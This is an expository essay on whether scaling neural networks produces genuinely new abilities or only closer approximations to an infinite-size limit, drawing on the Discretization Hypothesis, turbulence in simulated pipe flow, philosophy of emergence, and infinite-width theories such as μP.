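# Whether scaling deep learning produces new abilities or only closer approximations to a continuous limit

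## The question and the ideas it rests on

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on data. Chatbots, image generators and speech recognisers all use these networks, and for more than a decade engineers have improved them largely by making them bigger. Theorists disagree about why this works. Many suspect that a real network is a coarse approximation to an ideal network of infinite size, and that enlarging it only makes the approximation closer. Others hold that larger networks gain new kinds of abilities that small networks lack altogether. Both could be right, depending largely on what "new" means.

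### Networks, loss and training

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable constants. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a numerical code for a stretch of text. These numbers pass through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the total, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Without the nonlinear rule, a hundred layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't. The last layer's output is the network's answer, which for a language model is a probability for each possible next word.

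The weights are the network's parameters. Width is the number of units in each layer, and depth is the number of layers. In the simplest design, every unit has one weight for each unit in the previous layer, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters, while doubling the depth only doubles it.

A new network has random weights and gives useless answers. Training improves them by reducing the loss, which is the average prediction error over a set of examples. Write θ for the whole list of parameters, f(x; θ) for the network's answer to an input x, and y for the right answer. With n examples, the loss is

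L(θ) = (1/n) × the sum over all examples of error(f(x; θ), y).

The standard way to bring it down is gradient descent. The computer works out the gradient ∇L, meaning how steeply the loss would rise with a small increase in each parameter, and then moves every parameter a little way downhill:

new θ = old θ − η × ∇L(old θ).

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. Training repeats the update many thousands of times. Engineers then measure the loss on new examples, because a network can do well on its training data just by memorising it.

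A one-parameter example shows the effect of step size. Let the loss be θ²/2. Its slope is θ, so each update with step size η multiplies θ by (1 − η). Starting from θ = 1, two steps of 0.5 end at 0.25. Ten steps of 0.1 cover the same total "training time" and end at 0.349, and a hundred steps of 0.01 end at 0.366. These results approach 0.368, the endpoint of gradient flow, which is the idealised process in which the steps shrink to nothing while their number grows to match. Large steps can also stop θ from settling at all. It settles if η is below 2 and diverges if η is above 2. With η = 3, for example, it runs 1, −2, 4, −8.

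Network size has its own regularities. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, count one of them among their reasons for thinking a theory possible: within a family of similar designs, the final loss follows a power law in the network's size, the amount of data and the amount of computation. A formula fitted to such measurements is a scaling law. For size alone, its basic form is

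L(N) = L∞ + A / N^α,

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the network grew, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. Power laws are slow. If α were 0.1, a network ten times larger would cut the reducible part of the loss by about a fifth, and halving it would take a network about a thousand times larger. Nobody can yet predict the exponents reliably from first principles.

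The formula is weak evidence for the approximation view. It fits that view, since it is a constant plus a correction that shrinks toward zero with scale. But loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, so it can fall smoothly even when individual skills do not improve smoothly.

### An exchange about meshes and waterfalls

In April 2026 Imbue, an AI company that funds part of this research, released a podcast episode to accompany the paper. The guests were the paper's two lead authors: Jamie Simon, a theorist with a doctorate in physics and a research fellow at Imbue, and Daniel Kunin, a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley. Josh Albrecht, Imbue's co-founder and chief technology officer, asked many of the questions.

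Simon began with the idea of a limit. In the expression 5 + 1/x, the second term shrinks toward zero as x grows, so for a large enough x the answer is practically 5. Physicists use the same idea for gases. A box of 100 particles is very hard to describe, but a lungful of air, with more than 10²⁰, follows a simple law. Simon gave a depth of 100 and a width of 10,000 as typical of a large language model, which in the simplest design would mean about ten billion weights, and thought it unsurprising that we could learn something about such a system from mathematics done at infinite width and depth. Simon added that networks are "maybe not continuous in every way."

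Simon then moved to simulation. Engineers cannot compute how a beam flexes or a fluid flows at every point in space, so they divide the volume into a mesh and compute the motion at the mesh points. A finer mesh gives a more accurate answer. Perhaps a neural network is this sort of mesh, and making it bigger helps for the same reason.

Albrecht liked the idea because it made networks less magical. Albrecht said that we do not know exactly how water moves in a glass, but we know it will not jump out, and refining the simulation will not change that. In that sense, scaling up does nothing qualitatively different: "the scale is giving us better and better approximations." Simon agreed, but said one could also imagine that new abilities "become resolvable" once the mesh laid over all human text is fine enough. Albrecht gave the example that two particles will not make a very convincing waterfall,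 and Simon added that a handful of particles shows no turbulence or waves.

Albrecht's waterfall supports Simon's point, but the two remarks lead to different expectations. Someone who has only seen water stay in its glass expects a larger network to do the same things more accurately, while someone who has watched a simulation become turbulent as its mesh is refined expects unexpected behavior, even though the simulation's equations stay the same. Simon offered the second idea as something one could imagine, and named no ability of a language model that had appeared in this way.

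The two analogies also differ in which description is the approximation. Air consists of molecules, and the smooth gas of the textbooks is a convenient approximation of them. In a simulation, the smooth fluid is the target, and engineers approximate it with mesh cells because computers are finite. Treating a network as a mesh therefore implies that the infinite network is the better one, which is a stronger claim than saying that infinite networks are convenient for doing mathematics.

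### The Discretization Hypothesis

Simon and colleagues call this claim the Discretization Hypothesis. They write that many theorists share a heuristic belief that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large models, with width and depth taking the place of space and time in a physical simulation. The learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples used for each update) and the dataset size might fit the same scheme. The continuous limit is the infinite system that a network approaches as its width and depth grow without bound and its training steps shrink to zero. A real network's resolution is how finely it approximates this limit, and a finite-size effect is any difference between the network and the limit.

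They say the idea "has yet to be made precise or proven", though they also think that little in the mathematical study of large models makes sense without it. Their list of open problems includes whether it is the right way to understand finite networks and what the limiting system looks like. Part of the difficulty is that a network can grow in several dimensions at once. The limit it approaches can depend on how fast each dimension grows relative to the others, so there are so far several candidates for the continuous limit.

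A reviewer, in *Quick paper review*, judged the paper to be more a manifesto for one research agenda than a neutral assessment, but the paper does specify what would prove its hypothesis wrong. The hypothesis is, in effect, that finite-size effects typically worsen performance while saving data, time, memory and computation. It would be false if somebody showed that those effects bring a general benefit that nothing else can provide.

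The word "general" in that test rules out a single odd task on which a small network happens to win. The other condition is harder to meet, because a critic has to find an advantage that no repair to a huge network can reproduce. Suppose small networks did better on fresh examples because their randomness kept them from memorising. A defender could reply that anyone can deliberately add randomness to a huge network, and if that worked as well, the hypothesis would stand. The word "typically" makes the hypothesis even harder to refute. In the podcast, Simon made the bolder claim that essentially any practical system approximates an ideal one that would have performed better in several respects, and this version is easier to attack.

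What would a precise version look like? For width, Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, wrote one down. Let E(n, w, h) be the expected error on fresh examples of a network of width w, trained on n examples with settings h, such as the learning rate. Then the desired theorem is:

if w′ > w, then the minimum of E(n, w′, h) over all h is less than the minimum of E(n, w, h) over all h.

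A wider network performs better than a narrower one if both have their best possible settings, but a badly tuned wide network can easily do worse. The proof covers random feature models, which resemble a network with one hidden layer whose weights stay frozen at their random starting values, so that only the final layer is trained. The only setting to tune is a penalty on large weights. The proof also relies on a statistical simplification, which was accurate when checked against real data.

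The result is clean, but the model it describes is limited. Because the hidden weights are frozen, the model's internal representation of the data never changes, and training only reweights the features present at the start. The model therefore does no feature learning, which most theorists regard as central to the success of real networks.

*Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) proves a convergence result for depth. Each layer of a residual network adds a small correction to its input instead of replacing it, and the linear version omits the nonlinear rule. The paper shows that the gap between such a network, after training, and its infinitely deep counterpart shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the depth, so quadrupling the number of layers halves the gap. The Discretization Hypothesis requires this convergence, but it also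 requires the infinitely deep network to be better at its task, which the proof leaves open.

### What "qualitatively new" can mean

People who say that scale produces something qualitatively new may be making any of three claims, and only one of them would count against the Discretization Hypothesis if true.

In the mildest sense, an ability is emergent if large models have it and smaller ones lack it, whatever the cause. Refinement routinely produces such abilities, as random feature models show. In Simon and colleagues' 2023 theory, the task breaks up into separate patterns, and the model captures a share λ/(λ + γ) of each, where λ measures how readily the model learns the pattern and γ is a common cutoff that falls as the model gains units or examples. When γ is a hundred times λ, the model captures about 1 per cent of the pattern. When γ is a hundredth of λ, it captures 99 per cent.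 The shares cannot add up to more than the number of units or the number of examples, whichever is smaller, so a narrow model captures mainly the strongest patterns and almost none of the faint ones. Someone who tested for only one faint pattern would report that large models have an ability that small ones lack. Yet in these same models, wider is provably better all the way to infinite width.

A stronger claim is that the new ability arrives abruptly, at some threshold of scale. Sometimes the scoring method creates the abruptness, as critics of reported emergent abilities in language models have argued. This report calls a change a break if it stays abrupt on continuous measures and the scoring does not explain it. Even a break is compatible with approximation, as the one-parameter example shows. When the step size falls below 2, training switches from diverging to converging, and no choice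 of measure smooths out the switch, although the discrete process has only come closer to gradient flow. The example concerns step size rather than network size, but it shows that a change can be abrupt even when it comes from closer approximation. Breaks would make it harder to forecast large models from small ones. They would count against Albrecht's glass of water more than against the hypothesis.

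The remaining claim is that finite networks can do something the continuous limit cannot do at all. This contradicts the hypothesis outright, because the supposedly ideal system would lack an ability that its approximations have. To meet the test that Simon and colleagues set, the ability would also have to be generally useful and impossible to restore by other means.

One well-known apparent example is feature learning, which is absent from the neural tangent kernel limit, the infinite-width limit that theorists studied first. Microsoft's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* reports that the best models built on this limit do worse than ordinary finite networks, even when researchers compute the limit exactly. This would be a serious problem for the hypothesis if there were no other limit, but there is another, which scales down the network's output more strongly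 as the width N grows. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a blog post, explains that with a factor of 1/√N, each parameter moves by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the network widens. With 1/N, the parameters keep moving and the internal representation changes during training, so this limit does include feature learning. A claim that something is "absent from the limit" is therefore meaningless unless its author specifies which limit.

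Specialised units are a stronger candidate for something that the infinite-width limit misses. *Generalization and infinite width*, a post about joint work with the mathematician Kaarel Hänni, explains that the usual theory of this limit describes whole populations of interchangeable units. It therefore misses cases in some real networks where a single unit, or a small group, carries out a computation with no backup. The post treats this as new relative to the infinite-width picture. However, a proof explained in the post suggests that an infinitely wide network can often learn the same functions without this mechanism. In the limit that allows feature learning, the infinitely wide network can learn a yes-or-no function of a string of bits from a polynomial number of examples exactly when networks of some polynomial width can. (Here, "polynomial" means growing no faster than a fixed power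 of the string's length.) The proof concerns Bayesian learning, an idealised alternative to gradient descent, and its bounds get much worse as networks get deeper, so it does not settle the question for networks trained in practice.

If networks converge to their limit as they grow, any ability the limit lacks must eventually fade as size increases. The evidence for such an ability would be a skill that rises with scale and later declines, even with the best training settings at every size. The usual examples of qualitative novelty, skills that small models lack and the largest models have, show only the rise. The decline might also occur only at sizes no one can afford to train, in which case the hypothesis could be false and no one would find out by building bigger models.

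## How turbulence appears in a simulation when the grid is fine enough

Fluid simulation is a good way to test whether closer approximation can produce anything new, because physicists know exactly which equations a simulation approximates. Nobody has yet written down the system that a large neural network might be approximating. Knowing the fluid equations lets us quantify Simon's remark about turbulence.

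### The equations and the smallest eddies

The Navier-Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to every small parcel of fluid, so a parcel's mass times its acceleration equals the total force on it. Pressure pushes the parcel from high-pressure regions toward low, neighbouring parcels moving at other speeds drag on it through friction, and gravity may pull on it too. Viscosity measures the strength of the friction and is much higher in honey than in water. Another equation expresses the conservation of mass, which means that in an incompressible liquid as much flows into any region as flows out. The mathematics is difficult because a moving fluid carries its own velocity along. A fast streak that drifts into slower fluid speeds that fluid up, which changes where everything nearby goes next.

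Momentum keeps such disturbances going and friction damps them. The Reynolds number compares the two:

Re = U × D / ν,

where U is the average speed, D is the width of the pipe, and ν is the viscosity divided by the density. Water moving at half a metre per second through a pipe two centimetres wide has a Reynolds number of about 10,000. As Physics Today's *New experiments set the scale for the onset of turbulence* (2004) recounts, Osborne Reynolds drew water through a glass pipe in 1883, injected a thin stream of dye and watched for eddies. The flow typically changed from smooth, or laminar, to turbulent above a value of about 2,000, though the exact point was very sensitive to disturbances.

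In turbulent flow, large eddies break up into smaller ones, which break up in turn, until the eddies are so small that friction turns their motion into heat. This smallest size is the Kolmogorov scale, and a short argument gives its value. The largest eddies, with speed U and size D, hand on roughly their whole energy in the time D/U, so energy flows down to the small eddies at a rate of about U³/D per unit of mass. The only length that one can build from this rate and the viscosity is

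ℓ = (ν³ / (U³/D))^(1/4), which is D / Re^(3/4).

A grid that captures every eddy therefore needs about Re^(3/4) cells in each direction, or Re^(9/4) in three dimensions. At a Reynolds number of 10,000, that is about 1,000 cells across the pipe and a billion in a cube of that width. A tenfold rise in the Reynolds number multiplies the total by nearly 180. The estimate ignores constant factors, but it explains why engineers often use grids too coarse to capture every eddy.

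### A pipe simulated on finer and finer grids

Suppose an engineer simulates the pipe at Re = 10,000 with N cells across it, so that each cell has width Δx = D/N. The simplest scheme estimates how steeply a quantity q changes along the flow by comparing each cell with its upstream neighbour. For small cells,

(q here − q upstream) / Δx ≈ q′ − (Δx/2) × q″,

where q′ is the true slope and q″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The fluid carries q along at speed u, so the scheme multiplies this estimate by u, and the error becomes (uΔx/2) × q″. Real friction enters the equations in the same form, as ν × q″. The simulated fluid therefore behaves as if it had an extra viscosity of about uΔx/2, which engineers call artificial viscosity. Each cell stores a single number, so the scheme smears any sharp feature across a whole cell, much as friction would.

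Taking u to be the average speed U, the total viscosity is ν + UD/(2N), and the simulated flow has an effective Reynolds number of

1 / (1/Re + 1/(2N)).

Turbulence in pipes persists above about 2,040, which gives the following picture.

| Cells across the pipe | Artificial viscosity as a multiple of the real one | Effective Reynolds number | Lasting turbulence possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 196 | No |
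| 1,000 | 5 | 1,667 | No |
| 1,280 | 3.9 | 2,038 | Borderline |
| 2,000 | 2.5 | 2,857 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 6,667 | Yes |

The artificial viscosity falls in inverse proportion to the number of cells, with no sudden change at 1,280. An engineer who had tried only grids of up to 1,000 cells would have found smooth flow every time and might reasonably have concluded that finer grids only make the same answer more precise. Eddies could then appear on the next doubling, even though the equations never changed and each refinement only removed some of the error in how the grid approximates them. The error in the resulting flow can change abruptly while that approximation error shrinks smoothly.

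Refining the grid produces turbulence only if the continuous limit contains it. If the true Reynolds number were 1,500, the effective one could never exceed 1,500, and no grid would be fine enough to sustain turbulence, as in Albrecht's example of water staying in its glass. The threshold also depends on the method. A thousand cells should be roughly enough to capture every eddy at Re = 10,000, but this crude scheme produces none with that many. A scheme whose error shrinks with the square of the cell width would generally reach turbulence on a coarser grid. By analogy, the size at which a network gains an ability need not depend only on the ability, since a better design might gain it with fewer units.

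The figures are illustrative, and no actual program would switch to turbulent flow at exactly 1,280 cells, because artificial viscosity only roughly resembles real viscosity. Real viscosity acts equally in all directions, while artificial viscosity acts mainly along the flow, depends on how the cells line up with it, and nearly vanishes beside the wall, where the fluid is slow.

### How sharp the threshold is

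The figure of 2,040 comes from *The Onset of Turbulence in Pipe Flow* (Avila, Moxey and colleagues, 2011). Earlier published values mostly ranged from 1,700 to 2,300, with some above 3,000. They varied partly because smooth flow in a pipe withstands very small disturbances and needs a larger one to become turbulent. In a carefully made pipe, the team kept the flow smooth up to a Reynolds number of 4,400. A fine grid likewise allows turbulence but doesn't guarantee it. A network might also be large enough for a skill and still fail to learn it.

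The other reason is that turbulence near the threshold can die out again. The team sent water down a glass tube 15 metres long and 4 millimetres wide, and injected a jet for 8 to 20 milliseconds to create one patch of turbulence, known as a puff. Pressure sensors downstream recorded whether the puff had vanished, survived or split in two. Each data point typically took 2,000 repetitions, and the rarest splits took up to 60,000. The team found that once a puff has formed, its chances of splitting and of dying out in the next moment do not depend on its age.

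As the Reynolds number rises, puffs take longer on average to die and less time to split. Both times change smoothly but extremely fast. The unit of time here is how long the water takes to travel one pipe width. Extending the team's fitted curves to Re = 1,900 gives a puff that dies after about 2,500 units on average and would need more than 100 billion to split. At Re = 2,200, it splits after about 23,000 units and would need about 10¹⁸ to die. The curves cross at Re = 2,040 ± 10, above which puffs multiply faster than they disappear.

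So the threshold is the point where two smooth curves cross. Avila and colleagues found no Reynolds number at which splitting suddenly begins, and the chance that a puff splits within a fixed length of pipe rises along an S-shaped curve. In an endless pipe observed forever, there would be a break at the threshold, with the turbulent share of the fluid zero below it and positive above it. In a real pipe of limited length, the onset is steep but smooth. Refining the grid can move a simulation across a threshold of this kind, just as smaller steps moved the one-parameter example from diverging to converging.

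### Converging in statistics

Even on a finer grid, simulated eddies match the positions of real ones only for a short time, because turbulence is chaotic and tiny differences grow roughly exponentially. If an error doubles every second, an error of one part in a million reaches full size in about 20 seconds, and an error a thousand times smaller takes only about ten seconds longer.

The statistics do converge, such as the average drag, the mix of eddy sizes, and the average time before a puff splits. Avila and colleagues ran two independent programs that divide up the pipe in different ways, and also tested them at higher resolution. The two programs gave "statistically identical results", and their splitting times agreed closely with the experiments.

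The physicist Michael Berry's *Singular Limits* (2002) describes a simpler case of the same thing. Two torches shine on a wall, and their light waves interfere, so the brightness varies from point to point between zero and four times that of a single torch. As the wavelength shrinks, the bright and dark stripes get narrower without fading, until any eye or camera averages over them and registers twice the brightness of one torch.

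Comparing networks' outputs is a better test of whether they converge than comparing their weights. Two networks that start from different random weights will end training with different weights, so a mismatch there is little evidence against convergence. In Imbue's podcast, Kunin described an experiment in which two image generators trained on different datasets produced the same image from the same random noise once the models were big enough. The generators agreed on individual outputs, which is a closer match than two simulations of a turbulent flow can maintain for long.

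### Finer grids, faster flows and more molecules

Refining the grid is one of several ways to make turbulence appear, but the others are poor models of approximation. An experimenter can instead raise the Reynolds number. In a pipe, this could mean a faster flow, a less viscous fluid or a wider pipe, although *Is there an alternative infinite Reynolds number limit?* (2020) points out that in practice people just turn up the pump. This creates a different flow with a different correct solution. It doesn't make the earlier simulation wrong, because the original flow may really have been smooth.

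Adding molecules is different from refining the grid. The Navier-Stokes equations treat a fluid as continuous, which works only if even the smallest eddy contains a great many molecules. *The infinite Reynolds number limit* (2020) states that the Kolmogorov scale, the size of the smallest eddies, must be orders of magnitude larger than the distance between molecules. A handful of particles shows no turbulence because it is not yet a fluid. Simon used that example in the podcast to illustrate a finer mesh, but this mixes up two approximations. The grid cells approximate the continuous fluid, which is itself an approximation of the molecules.

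Widening a network is most like refining the grid, provided that engineers adjust the learning rate and other settings so that every width approaches the same limit. The task and the data then stay fixed while the network changes. The Discretization Hypothesis depends on this comparison. But laboratories usually add layers, text and training steps as well as width. More text of the same kind also counts as refinement, because it gives a closer approximation to the same statistical patterns. New kinds of text, such as code in a programming language that was missing from the earlier data, change what the network has to predict, which is more like turning up the pump. Extra layers could be either finer steps through the same computation or a longer computation.

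On the molecular reading, larger networks would vary less from one training run to the next, but there would be no reason to expect them to perform better, just as adding molecules to a box does not make a better gas. Loss falls steadily as networks grow, which favors the grid reading over the molecular one, but only weakly, since loss might fall for reasons unrelated to approximation.

It is harder to tell whether new behavior comes from refining the approximation or from changing its target. In principle, once the cells are smaller than the smallest eddy, a finer grid adds only precision, whereas raising the Reynolds number keeps adding finer eddies. But human text may have no equivalent of a smallest eddy. If it contains ever fainter patterns, refinement alone could keep revealing new abilities at every model size anyone can afford, so even if they kept appearing, that would not refute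 the view that larger models only approximate a continuous limit more closely.

### Whether new behaviour needs an infinite system

Physicists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether large systems have properties that the laws governing their parts cannot explain. The classic paper on this question is *More Is Different* (1972), by Anderson, a physicist at Bell Laboratories. Anderson accepted that ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws at every scale, but argued that knowing those laws is not enough to work out what large collections of particles will do.

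One of Anderson's examples shows how a steady change in quantity becomes a difference in kind. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. A quantum effect lets the nitrogen pass through the base, which turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it inverting at a measurable rate, although theory allows it. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, stays left-handed or right-handed. The same laws apply to all these molecules, but inversion becomes so rare in the larger ones that handedness is a lasting property.

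Such properties can be very hard to foresee. Anderson notes that physicists had all the laws they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials, 30 years before anyone explained it. Abilities can be new in this sense even if scaling only brings a model closer to a continuous limit. Even if theorists wrote down the exact limit of a language model, they might be unable to tell from it which abilities would appear or when.

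Robert Batterman, a philosopher of physics, makes a stronger claim, which depends on the difference between regular and singular limits. Let ε be a quantity that shrinks to zero, such as 1/N. In *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, Batterman (2004) calls a limit regular if the behaviour at small ε smoothly approaches the behaviour at ε = 0, and singular if the behaviour at zero is fundamentally different. Berry illustrates this with a maggot in a bitten apple. The smaller the piece of maggot you find, the worse the discovery, because you have eaten more of it, but finding no maggot is not the worst case. Turbulence is another example. As viscosity shrinks toward zero, turbulence keeps turning motion into heat at a rate that does not shrink to zero, whereas a smoothly flowing fluid with exactly zero viscosity would produce no heat.

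Berry thinks that limits in physics are usually singular, while Hooker, reviewing Batterman's book *The Devil in the Details*, treats sudden changes at the limit as the exception. Refining the grid at a fixed Reynolds number appears to be a regular limit, at least for the statistics of the flow, which is why engineers can trust it.

Batterman's main example is the phase transition, such as boiling or the sudden magnetisation of iron. Thermodynamics represents these changes as kinks or jumps in certain quantities. Statistical mechanics, the theory that starts from the particles, calculates the same quantities from a sum of exponential terms, one for each possible arrangement of the particles. If the number of arrangements is finite, the sum is smooth and has no kinks, so by the thermodynamic definition a finite amount of water cannot boil. The philosopher Craig Callender concluded that physicists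 take the definition too literally. Batterman replies that the qualitative difference between liquid and gas is real, and that understanding it requires an infinite system, even though every real system is finite. He makes a similar case for a dripping tap, where the Navier-Stokes equations produce infinite values when a drop breaks away.

If networks were like this, some ability might strictly exist only in the infinite network, even though people observe it in finite ones. *Less is Different* (Butterfield, 2011) shows how to avoid this odd conclusion. Jeremy Butterfield, a philosopher at Cambridge, calls behaviour emergent if it is new and robust compared with that of some other class of systems. In Butterfield's examples, one can deduce a strong form of the new behaviour by taking the limit, but a weaker, still striking form already appears in finite systems.

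For each N, the function g(x) equals −1 when x is below −1/N, +1 when x is above 1/N, and Nx in between. At x = 0.01, g is 0.1 when N is 10, 0.5 when N is 50, and 1 when N is 100 or more. The graph is a continuous ramp for every finite N, but it gets steeper as N grows and in the limit becomes a jump at zero. The change looks mysterious if we ask only whether the graph has a jump, since the answer is "no" for every finite N and "yes" at infinity, but the graph itself shows the jump taking shape as N grows. Butterfield points out that a standard model of a magnet behaves in nearly the same way. As an outside magnetic field reverses, the magnetisation swings from −1 to +1, and the swing gets steeper as the number of atoms rises.

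This makes Batterman's argument much less mysterious. We may well need infinite systems to define a phase transition exactly, but it doesn't follow that finite systems lack one. *Is there an alternative infinite Reynolds number limit?* argues similarly that a turbulent fluid can come arbitrarily close to the behaviour expected at infinite Reynolds number without having zero viscosity.

New behaviour also does not require a singular limit. Butterfield's example is a roulette wheel with alternating red and black sections, spun with an unknown bias. With only a few sections, the bias could strongly favour red. As the sections become more numerous and narrower, the chance of red approaches one half for any bias that varies smoothly enough around the wheel. This fairness is new and robust, but the limit is regular. Conversely, Wayne (2010), in *Emergence and Singular Limits*, describes an oscillator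 whose behaviour can be fully explained at the base level even though singular limits are present. Knowing whether a network's limit is regular is therefore not enough to determine whether its abilities are new.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from comparing different things. *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence* argues that phase transitions are emergent when one goes from a few components to many, while the theory of heat still reduces to the theory of particles. Similarly, the turbulence that appears in the simulated pipe on a grid of 2,000 cells is new compared with a grid of 100, but it is not yet a very good approximation to the exact equations.

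Butterfield also endorses the philosopher Paul Mainwood's practical rule that a finite system undergoes a phase transition if its infinite limit has one and the system is large enough. "Large enough" is vague, as are everyday terms like "boiling", and it depends on what one is measuring. Near some transitions, the distance over which particles influence one another grows until it is comparable to the size of the sample, and the sample no longer behaves as if it were infinite. Applied to a network, the rule would count an ability as a product of refinement if the limit has it and the network is large enough to show it. But anyone applying the rule to a network would first have to find out what the limit is, which a physicist studying a magnet does not have to do.

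## What a network converges to as its width grows

Theorists have come closest to working out a network's continuous limit in the case of width. They have found two candidate limits, and the network learns features in only one of them. The limit it approaches depends on how engineers rescale its output and learning rate as they add units.

### Dividing the output by √N or by N

Consider a network with a single hidden layer of N units:

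f(x) = (1/N^p) × the sum over all units i of aᵢ × φ(wᵢ · x).

The list wᵢ holds the weights leading into unit i, aᵢ is the weight leading out of it, and φ is the nonlinear rule. Every weight starts as a random number, positive or negative, with a typical size of about 1. The power p is either ½ or 1, so the network divides its total by √N or by N.

When the sum of the N terms is divided by √N, the output before training is about 1, because the terms have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √N. Changing one incoming weight affects only one term, so the output responds with a slope of about 1/√N. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its slope, which at a constant learning rate means a move of about 1/√N per step. These moves all push the output in the same direction, so their effects add up to about N × (1/√N) × (1/√N) = 1. The output therefore changes substantially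 even though each weight moves only slightly, by about a thousandth in a network with a million units.

If the network divides by N instead, the slope is only 1/N. At a constant learning rate, the output would then change by N × (1/N) × (1/N) = 1/N, so a very wide network would hardly train. The learning rate therefore has to grow in proportion to N, which makes each weight move by about N × (1/N) = 1, regardless of width.

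| | Divide by √N | Divide by N |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | about 1 | about 1/√N |
| Slope of the output for one weight | 1/√N | 1/N |
| Learning rate | constant | proportional to N |
| Movement of each weight | 1/√N | about 1 |
| Change in the output | about 1 | about 1 |

In the √N limit, each unit responds to a given input after training just as it did before. The features stay frozen, and a single fixed function governs the whole of training:

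K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′), measures how much a training step that corrects the network's output on x′ also changes its output on x. K settles at its average value because it sums contributions from a huge number of random units, and it stays there during training because the weights barely move. The network's measure of how similar two inputs are is therefore fixed before training begins.

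When the network divides by N, the weights move and K changes with them. The output is the average of a × φ(w · x) over all the units, so no individual unit matters much. At infinite width, this becomes an average over a smooth probability distribution of units, which training gradually reshapes. Theorists call this the mean-field limit, after a method in physics that tracks a population of particles instead of each particle. A finite network is roughly a sample of N units from the infinite network's distribution.

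The mean-field limit was at first a theory of networks with one hidden layer. According to Simon and colleagues, Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended it to networks of any depth in 2021, using scaling rules called the maximal update parameterization, or μP. These rules keep the √N factor in the hidden layers and apply the stronger mean-field factor only to the output layer. Yang and Hu also found that under any scaling rule where training neither stalls nor explodes, the features either stay fixed or evolve during training.

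The strength of feature learning can also vary. In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) divided the output of μP networks by a further constant γ, which they varied from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. A small γ freezes the features even under μP, while a large γ forces the weights to move further. With fresh data at every step and a suitable learning rate for each γ, networks with a large γ usually matched or beat those with γ = 1, though the gains levelled off. At very large γ the loss stayed flat for a long time before dropping, so the best settings would have looked like failures in a short training run. Each γ has its own infinite-width limit, so choosing μP does not by itself determine a single continuous limit.

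### Whether feature learning is a finite-size effect

A small experiment shows how much the scaling rule matters. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) widened a four-layer image classifier from width 128 under both the √N rule and μP, matching the two versions so that training was identical at width 128. Under the √N rule, wider networks trained more slowly and made more errors because their features changed less during training as width increased. Under μP, wider networks trained slightly faster.

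Someone who knew only the √N rule would think this refutes the Discretization Hypothesis, because the narrow network outperforms the wide ones, the infinite network performs worst, and the finite networks' advantage comes from feature learning.

Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, built a detailed theory on roughly this view. They start from the limit with frozen features and treat a real network of width n as a series of corrections to it:

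trained network = infinite-width term + (first correction)/n + (second correction)/n² + …

Strictly, each term describes a probability distribution over trained networks, because the starting weights are random. In the infinite-width term, units do not influence one another, and the internal representation of each input does not change during training. Feature learning first appears in the 1/n correction, whose size depends on the ratio of depth to width, L/n. If the ratio is close to zero, the network has many layers but gains little from them. If it is small but not negligible, the units interact and the network learns features. If it is large, the network is chaotic, and its results vary greatly with the starting weights. The best ratio lies in between, so on this account a network can be too wide for its depth. The ratio is 0.01 for the language model that Simon called typical, which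 has 100 layers and a width of 10,000.

Roberts and Yaida's theory is close to the opposite of the Discretization Hypothesis, but μP removes most of the conflict. Feature learning is a finite-size effect under the √N rule but survives at infinite width under μP. It does not meet the test that Simon and colleagues set, because an engineer can get the same benefit by rescaling the output. The theory is still a good warning about what happens when engineers widen networks without rescaling them.

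### Comparing networks of many widths

A limit with feature learning exists in theory, but real networks may be far from it. To test this, Vyas and colleagues trained μP networks of many widths and compared much more than their final scores. In most experiments, they trained on fresh data instead of repeating a small dataset, so that memorisation would not distort the comparison.

The image experiments used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer residual network, trained to classify pictures from CIFAR-5m, a collection of five million tiny images, and about a million photographs from ImageNet, a harder set with many more categories. The text experiments used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Four-layer transformers were trained to fill in hidden words in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and a larger model was trained on 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of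 words) of web text.

Sufficiently wide networks had nearly identical loss curves. On CIFAR-5m, a width of 128 was enough for the curves to match this closely over a full pass through the data. On ImageNet, it took a width of about 512 over four passes, with the images randomly altered each time, and on Wikitext-103 it took about 4,000 over one pass. Engineers use widths like these, and GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, has a width of 12,288.

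Two networks with matching loss curves can make mistakes on different questions, so Vyas and colleagues also looked at individual held-out images and individual hidden words. The score their networks gave to the right answer also converged as width grew, and it did so throughout training.

The networks' internals also agreed across widths. In the CIFAR-5m networks, the inputs to the units of a late layer followed a bell curve before training and a quite different distribution afterwards, which was nearly the same at every large width. This fits the mean-field picture, in which training reshapes a population of units and a wider network is a larger sample from it. The similarities between a layer's representations of different images also converged, as did the transformers' attention matrices, which record how strongly the model connects each word with the others. Early in training, the loss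 fluctuations from one batch to the next matched across widths too.

Nobody can train an infinitely wide network, so the team used the widest one it had as a stand-in. But the differences between successive widths could in principle shrink without the networks approaching a limit, just as the sums 1, 1 + ½, 1 + ½ + ⅓ and so on change by less each time yet grow forever. To check, the team fitted the final training losses on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 to a constant plus C/N^β, where N is the width. The fit was excellent, and β was far enough above zero to suggest that the losses do converge.

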